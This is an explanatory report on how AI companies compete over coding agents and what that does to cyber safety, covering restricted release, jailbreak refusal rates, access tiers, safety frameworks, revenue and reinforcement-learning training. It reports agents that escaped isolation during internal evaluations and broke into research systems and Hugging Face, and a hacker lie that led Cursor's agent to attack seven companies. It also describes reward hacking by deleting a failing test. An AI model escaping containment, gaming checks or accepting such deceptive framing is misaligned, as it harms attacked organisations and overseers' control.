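# Competition among AI companies on coding ability, and what it does to safety

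## What are coding agents, and how can a company restrict one?

A coding agent is a language model with access to tools that let it read, write, run and test software over many steps. Programmers already use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex daily. The skill that lets an agent repair a program also helps it find weaknesses in one. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals to governments, OpenAI acknowledges that the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also help criminals steal passwords and speed up attacks. A better model is therefore both a product that customers want and a tool for breaking into computers. The company that has just trained it must decide who may use it, while rivals are perhaps a few weeks behind.

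Rival companies sometimes release models only days apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents, against 65.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. At its launch, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a different test, of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Because those two scores covered slightly different sets of tasks (122 for Astra, 113 for Fable), they are weak evidence of who is ahead, and the release dates are a better indication of how close the race is.

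OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete here with two other American companies, Meta and xAI. All five build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France are among the makers of open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), so its maker cannot withdraw or monitor it. Restricting one company's model therefore helps only until a freely downloadable model can do the same work.

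### One small task, and how a model learns to do it

Suppose an online shop gives a discount on orders of ten items or more, but a customer who ordered exactly ten was charged full price. A programmer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent's model only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, passes it the request and a list of tools. When the model writes a command, such as one to open a file, the harness carries it out and returns the result as text.

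The agent searches the code for the word "discount" and finds a line that applies the lower price when the quantity is greater than ten. It guesses that the line should cover ten as well, edits it, and runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. One test fails because the invoice page repeats the old rule in a second file. The agent reads the error message, corrects that file too, and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it reports to the programmer, who can accept or reject the change.

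Larger jobs use the same loop. In Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), engineering professor Daniel Alabi described one of OpenAI's security models as useful for "finding bugs, proposing patches, running tests, interpreting failures and iterating". Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an extreme case, an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days until they had built a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

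Two stages of training produce this ability. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and code and adjust its parameters until it predicts the next piece well. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, and lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check such as a test suite determines whether each attempt earns a reward, and the training program makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Software suits this method because the check takes little computing power and needs no human judge. But a model can fool the check. An agent that deletes the failing invoice test gets a passing result while the shop's software remains broken. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*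 credits that model to work on both stages and on alignment, the effort to make a model act as its makers and users intend.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security, like a cellar window latch that does not quite catch. An exploit is working code or input that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised behaviour, like a bent wire that opens the window from outside. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists yet. Unlike a bad latch, which affects one building, a flaw in a popular program is present on every machine that runs it.

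In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe real cases from their testing of an Anthropic model. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but the testers thought this one would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A vulnerability therefore does not always yield an exploit, and a model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at building exploits for them.

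The procedure behind these finds was the same as in the discount repair, but the goal was different. The testers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the agent a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it finished with either a bug report and a demonstration or no finding. Offensive cyber ability means skill at finding vulnerabilities, building exploits and carrying out attacks on computer systems. Evaluators measure it partly in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attack without harming anyone. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is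 right, a company cannot easily build a strong coding model without them, so it has to control who uses the model and for what.

### Six ways to hold back

A company can restrict a model without changing its abilities. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its two products are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply and pass Anthropic's vetting. Both are examples of restricted release, which means offering a model, or its riskiest functions, only to selected users or only behind extra safeguards. From mildest to strictest, a company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests automatically, run a trusted-access programme, release the model to named partners, keep it in-house, or not train it. Most companies combine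 several of these.

Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining certain requests, such as one to write an exploit. Ordinary customers lose little. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the general version of that model reviews code for flaws and patches them, but declines to produce even a demonstration exploit. However, people can disguise what they want. A prompt that gets round a refusal is called a jailbreak, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and an attacker can keep trying. A simple lie can also work. Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers convinced the agent in Cursor, a code editor, that a break-in was only a simulation, and used it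 to attack seven companies.

Classifiers are separate programs that score requests, and often the model's reasoning and actions too, and block whatever looks dangerous. When one blocks a request to Fable 5.2, an older Anthropic model answers instead. (This is presumably why Fable's score in OpenAI's comparison covered only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard had removed nine in which a fallback model took part.) Classifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's checks would sometimes halt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security. And a filter that judges requests one at a time will pass a dangerous project whose parts all look harmless. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes one such project, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains a second model on them. Enough coding answers, even harmless ones, may teach the second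 model skills useful for attacks, and it does not have the first model's safeguards.

Defenders have a complaint about both measures, because testing a repair often means attacking it. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked the default GPT-5.5 to build a demonstration exploit for a published flaw so they could confirm a fix. The system flagged the conversation and pointed the user to a trusted-access programme. Such programmes give vetted security workers functions that a company withholds from other users. OpenAI's programme is now part of Daybreak, its wider cyber defence effort, and has two tiers. The Hacker News (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as a tier for defensive work such as responding to incidents and managing vulnerabilities. Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models for offensive testing. OpenAI states in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that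 it aims to equip trusted defenders before attackers use such abilities at scale.

Which requests the model will answer depends heavily on the user's access tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced requests in testing, such as requests to chain exploits together or bypass a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5%, and the version for Blue members answered 2%, so Blue membership made almost no difference for that sort of work at the time. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers object to the limits on Blue because they put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model. The opposite worry is that access is too loose, since a vetted member can misuse it or have their account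 stolen. OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements with the successor model, GPT-6 Cyber.

In a release to named partners, the company chooses who gets the model instead of taking open applications. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, giving it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers under the name Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues say the purpose was to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. People who maintain software but are not on the list get no such head start, except through flaws that others report to them. The restriction can also fail. If a report on The Verge Today is right, at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos.

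Keeping a model in-house largely prevents misuse by outsiders, provided nobody steals the parameters, but it does not limit what the model may do by itself while staff test it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running internal cyber evaluations with some safeguards reduced to see the models' full ability. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly treats developing and testing a model as a source of risk in its own right, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

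The remaining option is not to train the model, or to stop partway. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back one large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up is called pacing. It removes the danger from one model, but not from the models of competitors who carry on or from open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Defenders also go without whatever the missing model would have found.

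### Safety frameworks, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In principle, companies choose among these measures by following a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

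A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, which roughly means many more of the attacks that already happen. It might do that by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The top level, Critical, roughly means attacks without precedent. A model reaches it if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target (one whose owners have deliberately strengthened it), given only a general goal.

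For a High model, OpenAI requires protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, the requirements begin during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The 2025 text did not yet contain a standard for those safeguards, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one.

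Much depends on the company's judgement, since words like "many", "hardened" and "reasonably" have no numbers attached. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework also has a section on marginal risk, meaning how much danger a release adds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and that the safeguards were good enough to release it. Between those dates, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, though the September decision still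 used the 2025 definition of Critical.

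## Why do AI companies compete so hard on coding?

Holding back a coding model costs a company money, because programmers are some of its best customers. Anthropic learned this partly by accident. Claude Code began as a side project by an engineer, Boris Cherny, and so many of his colleagues started using it that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether anyone was forcing them to. Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* (Bloomberg, February 2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public release and had since grown to $2.5 billion. OpenAI, which was used to leading, was now racing to catch up.

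The most obvious motive is money. Companies also compete hard on coding because customers can easily switch suppliers, a lead in coding is easy to see, and a model that writes good code helps its maker build the next one.

### How much money coding brings in

AI companies usually state their revenue as a run rate, which is their sales over a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a full year. The table shows how Anthropic's run rate has grown. The last figure is from a company filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and the earlier ones are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

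| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | over $47 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion |

A run rate makes a fast-growing company's revenue look higher, because it treats the latest month as typical. But Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, broadly supports these numbers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives actual revenue of $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026.

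OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its finance chief put annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025. A press report put it at more than $40 billion in mid-August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion at the end of September. The two reports came less than seven weeks apart, so either OpenAI grew extraordinarily fast or the figures measure slightly different things.

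In February 2026, Claude Code accounted for $2.5 billion of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, or about 18%. Coding's total share is probably higher, because many programmers use Anthropic's models through other companies' products, such as Cursor, and that income presumably does not count as Claude Code revenue.

Coding agents are lucrative because of how customers pay. Anthropic charges mostly by use, a model it calls "pay-for-intelligence", and measures use in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists prices from around July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs three and a half cents. An agent fixing the shop's discount bug might read 200,000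 tokens of code and test results over many steps and write 10,000, which costs $2.50, about 70 times as much. A programmer may set off dozens of such jobs in a day. Ghaffary reports, citing Anthropic, that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The opening price valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, which assumes a lot of growth. Before the listing, Dagens PS's Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* found that hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200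 billion in revenue for 2028. That is more than twice the run rate of October 2026.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with roughly $70 billion due within a year. In its filing, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns that slower growth could leave it short of cash or even in default on its loans, because much of its computing bill is fixed while customers pay only for what they use. If a safety review delayed a model by two months, Anthropic would still owe those fixed costs.

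Anthropic could survive such a delay, however. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what falls due in the coming year, and customers would keep paying for its older models. The pressure comes from the growth it would miss and from investors' expectations.

Anthropic acknowledges those expectations in a draft of its IPO prospectus, which Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed for Reuters in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It tells investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It also says that safety work is resource-intensive, has unclear returns, and competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Wang and Soni also cite a figure Anthropic had published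 separately, showing that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

A company can write all of this and still hold back a model it thinks is dangerous. In the same filing, Anthropic says it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and admits that it may get this wrong. The warnings are also weak evidence of how the company will behave. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The passage on release cadence is stronger evidence, because in it Anthropic explains how it makes its money.

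The autumn of 2026 offered an early example. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS reports the company's explanation, which was that the call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, and current ones did not need the brake. That is consistent. It also leaves Anthropic free to compete with everything it now sells. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and he thinks it plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. (A prospectus is written to sell shares, so Anthropic may be willing to give up more than it cares to tell investors.)

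Being listed may add to the pressure on Anthropic, though shareholders cannot simply vote for faster releases. The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance profit against the public good. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also wondered whether AI companies would rethink some of their guardrails as competition grows, particularly from Chinese open-weight models that refuse fewer requests.

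But in late September OpenAI, which was also thought to be approaching a listing, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Anthropic tells its investors that it expects the market to reward safe and trustworthy systems. This may well be right for banks and hospitals, which have a lot to lose from an agent that misbehaves, but Anthropic has not yet shown it, because it cannot say what return it gets on its safety spending.

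### Customers who can leave

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A seven-week safety review could therefore use up a typical lead. A lead matters commercially only if customers switch to the leading model. Many coding customers probably can, because the harness is separate from the model, so a programmer can often change the model and keep everything else the same. Cursor, for instance, lets its users choose among models from several companies.

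Contracts do little to keep customers from leaving. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many of its large clients had no long-term contract. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, but the five largest still accounted for about a quarter of revenue. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the big customers include Microsoft and SpaceX. SpaceX is also a direct competitor, because it owns xAI.

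Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how much an AI company's revenue growth might slow when its models fall behind a competitor's. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, then grew by 47% between the second and the third, which would still be very fast for almost any other business. thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's for a time, though he also mentions seasonal effects and customers' concerns about how Anthropic retained their data. GPT-6 Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, because OpenAI released it in September, the last month of the quarter.

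Sales picked up again after Opus 5.5 came out near the end of September. October's run rate of $81 billion was about a fifth higher than the average pace of the third quarter. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calls this a startling one-month surge but notes Anthropic's warning that growth may slow sharply. The timing fits the claim that new models drive revenue, but this is only one episode in a market that was already growing quickly.

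Rivals also compete on price. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. It charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, less than a third of the price of Fable 5. The actual saving was smaller, because Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model. According to Taboga, running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5.

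Taboga argues that the big American companies are better protected than such prices suggest. Customers buy a whole service, including reliable capacity, a contract they trust and tools their staff already know, and replacing all of that is a nuisance. Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. Market prices also seem to support his argument. Over the days around the release, shares in Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, fell by 35%, while a futures contract tied to Anthropic's value lost under 2%. Taboga warns that other news moved prices in those days and that the futures were thinly traded, so this evidence is suggestive at best. His argument also applies better to a bank that has spent a year connecting a model to its systems than to a programmer choosing a model from a menu in Cursor.

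This is probably why companies want to own the tool as well as the model. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI would lose the income from Cursor's users, at least until they moved to Codex, but it would stop supplying its best models to a competitor's product. SpaceX could use Cursor to steer programmers towards xAI's models.

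### Scores that everyone can see

Customers can only switch to the best model if they can tell which one it is, and in coding that looks easy. The test suites used to reward a model during training can also score the finished model, whereas a lawyer needs an hour to judge a legal brief. So progress in coding is fast and visible, and when a company falls behind, it and its customers find out within days.

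For a long time the most prominent ranking was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. A problem counts as solved if the tests that used to fail now pass and nothing else has broken. When OpenAI introduced the set in August 2024, its GPT-4o model solved about a third of the problems. By the end of 2025, the best models solved about four-fifths.

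In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. It also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. A model that repaired every bug correctly might therefore score only about 84%, and one that scored much higher might have done so partly by reproducing published answers from its training data. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

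OpenAI had suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published Pro in September 2025 with longer and harder problems. The best models at first solved about 23% of them, but scores climbed quickly again, and Pro has since ended up like Verified.

The rise from a third to four-fifths was mostly real. Businesses have raised their spending on these models many times over, which they would hardly have done if the models had only memorised old bug reports. The audit does, however, undermine the use of small differences to declare a winner. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 4.4 percentage points on FrontierSWE v2. That is a different test from Verified and may be a better one, but faulty problems made up nearly four times that percentage of Verified, and nobody had shown how many there were until the benchmark had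 been in use for 18 months.

Companies have strong reason to compete over small differences in coding scores, because they want to announce a higher score than their rivals' when they launch a model. The easiest way to get one is to train heavily on problems that resemble the test, which raises the score more than it improves the product. Customers can see that one model scores four points higher than another, but safety has no equivalent score, so they have no similar way to see that a company spent an extra month checking what its model would do unsupervised.

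### Models that help to build their successors

Staff at AI companies write programs that prepare data, run training and test the results, so a better coding model makes them faster. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added an index of who directs the work and said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

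Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the index. The share of merged code measures volume, so a thousand lines of routine tests count for more than the ten lines that make a training run work.

OpenAI has reached a similar judgement about its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI says Astra is the first model it has released that meets the High level for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach that level.

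thezvi lists the five tests behind the decision. In one, the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find out what went wrong. In another, it writes a small program that must do a calculation faster than an existing version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output. A third asks it to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy, and here he sees a huge jump. The remaining two ask it to improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and to build models that compete with reference solutions on competition data. He thinks the tests too few to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff see in daily use.

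All five are tasks with a score, the kind coding models do best. None of them measures whether a model can choose a research question worth months of computing time. That may be partly why Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, despite all the code Claude writes. Suppose a new model takes ten months to build, and staff spend three of those writing code and seven waiting for training runs, studying results and deciding what to try next. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the three months shrink to about nine days, but the project still takes more than seven months. To double the pace, the agent would have to shorten the other seven months as well.

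Anthropic's models show signs of faster progress, but these are hard to interpret. thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now score about the same. A company that is catching up and has far more money than before will improve quickly for a while, whether or not its models are doing the research.

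If the best model speeds up work on its successor, the company leading in this kind of automation might pull further ahead with each generation, until no rival could catch it. But if a rival has an equally good model seven weeks later, it gets the same help seven weeks later, and the gap stays about the same. Epoch's count suggests that leaders were not pulling away, at least up to June 2026, since the lead could hardly have changed hands 17 times if they had been. The count is weaker evidence about the months since then, when most of the rise in Anthropic's index took place.

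Companies are acting on the possibility that their models can help build better ones. By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, the company's core plan is to "close the loop" so that its models improve themselves, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the prospectus's warning that using AI to speed up the company's research may advance its models' abilities faster than its safety work can keep up. A company that withholds a model from the public loses sales and may lose customers. But restricting the release does little to weaken the motive to build such a model, because the company's own engineers can still use it to build the next one.

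## How does learning to write code make a model better at attacking software?

Companies train models to write code because customers pay for it and their own engineers need it. This training also makes the models better at breaking into computers. In pre-training, a model learns what code usually looks like, which helps it notice code that is wrong. In reinforcement learning, it learns to keep working on an unfamiliar program until an automatic check passes, and looking for a vulnerability is similar work.

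### Predicting the next piece of code

During pre-training, the model reads a stretch of text or code and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the three tokens that actually came next. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss. The perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to that power, or about 2.15. This means the model's average uncertainty was about the same as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

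In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was kept out of training so that the models could not recite it.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
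| below 0.8 | below about 2.2 | strong ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | new results on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki does not state the base of the logarithm, so the middle column uses the natural logarithm, the usual choice in machine learning. The fall from 2.7 to 2.1 applies to every token, and a line of code might have 20 tokens. A model at 0.76 gives a typical line of that length about 100 times the probability that GPT-3.5 would have given it.

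To predict code this well, a model has to keep track of what the code is for. In the online shop from the earlier example, a comment might say that the discount applies to ten items or more. A model that connects the comment with the next line will give "at least ten" a high probability there and "more than ten" a low one. If the file contains "more than ten" anyway, the line may be a bug, because improbable code is often wrong. Many vulnerabilities are improbable in the same way, for instance when a program checks the length of its input in nine places but not in the tenth. The public web also holds decades of bug reports, patches and accounts of break-ins, and a model cannot predict those well without learning something about how flaws lead to attacks.

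That explanation is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it. They show that some abilities appeared as perplexity fell, and Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

Small differences between the figures may not mean much either. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the publication in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But he points out that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so a new tokeniser can change the figure even if the model is no better or worse. OpenAI also admits that it had little held-out data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

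Perplexity also fails to capture much of a model's ability. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that GPT-5.2 predicted code hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Yet SWE-bench Verified scores rose steeply in roughly the second half of that period. If OpenAI's models are typical, most of that gain came from the second stage of training and from better harnesses. GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, had about the same perplexity as GPT-5.5 a year later. But it lacked the later model's training in step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026.

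OpenAI then treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes it as the company's most cyber-capable frontier reasoning model so far. Perplexity had also started to fall again with GPT-5.3. So better prediction probably helps with attacks, but a model needs further training before it can make much use of what it has learned.

### Eight attempts at one bug

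Suppose a company uses the shop's discount bug as a task in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training program has the model attempt the repair eight times from the same starting files, and the attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The program runs the shop's tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In this example, two of the eight attempts pass and receive a reward of 1.

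A widely used method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

With two passes out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass therefore scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of the passing attempts become a little more likely in that situation and those of the failing attempts a little less likely. The size of each push depends on the score. (The large American companies rarely publish their exact formulas, so theirs may differ in detail.)

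Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, it would have scored +2.65, whereas seven passing attempts would have scored only +0.38 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every result equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

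The tests check only the end result, so training reinforces every step in a passing attempt, including useless steps and even cheating that the tests missed. Over many thousands of tasks, useless steps appear in passes and failures alike, so their effects mostly cancel out. Useful steps appear more often in passes, so training reinforces them overall. One such step might be searching for other copies of a rule before changing the first. That habit helps with an online shop's code and also with an operating system's, whether the goal is to repair the system or attack it.

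Developers can also train attack skills directly, by changing the task and the check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on its open-weight models, describes rewarding agents for reproducing known vulnerabilities. The agent gets a project's source code, a running copy of the program and one confirmed flaw, and must find an input that triggers the flaw. A complex program can crash in dozens of other ways, so the check compares the type and location of the crash with those recorded for the original. Because the check also serves as the reward, Xiaomi's researchers want it to be accurate, consistent and inexpensive to run, the same requirements that a test suite for ordinary repairs has to meet. They chose this task partly because OSS-Fuzz, a public project that searches open-source software for flaws, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases, far more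 than they could get for any other security task.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) applies a method from work on software-engineering agents to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice program to recover a hidden piece of text. The paper's software builds the environment for an exercise in half a second on average, while an expert can need up to an hour to do it by hand. A company that already trains coding agents therefore has most of what it needs to train attacking agents.

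It is less clear whether training on ordinary coding has the same effect. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a September paper on training models for cybersecurity, compared models within the same families and found that coding-oriented training "does not reliably transfer" to capture-the-flag exercises. Some models became substantially worse at them, while others clearly improved. According to the researchers, the outcome depended on whether the training examples taught the kind of security reasoning the exercises needed.

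Capture-the-flag exercises are a demanding test of whether coding skill transfers to attacking software, because they include areas such as cryptography and forensics that have little to do with fixing ordinary bugs. Finding a flaw in source code is much closer to debugging, so coding skill may well transfer better there. Still, the study is evidence against the simple claim that any training in coding makes a model a better attacker.

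### What repairing and attacking have in common

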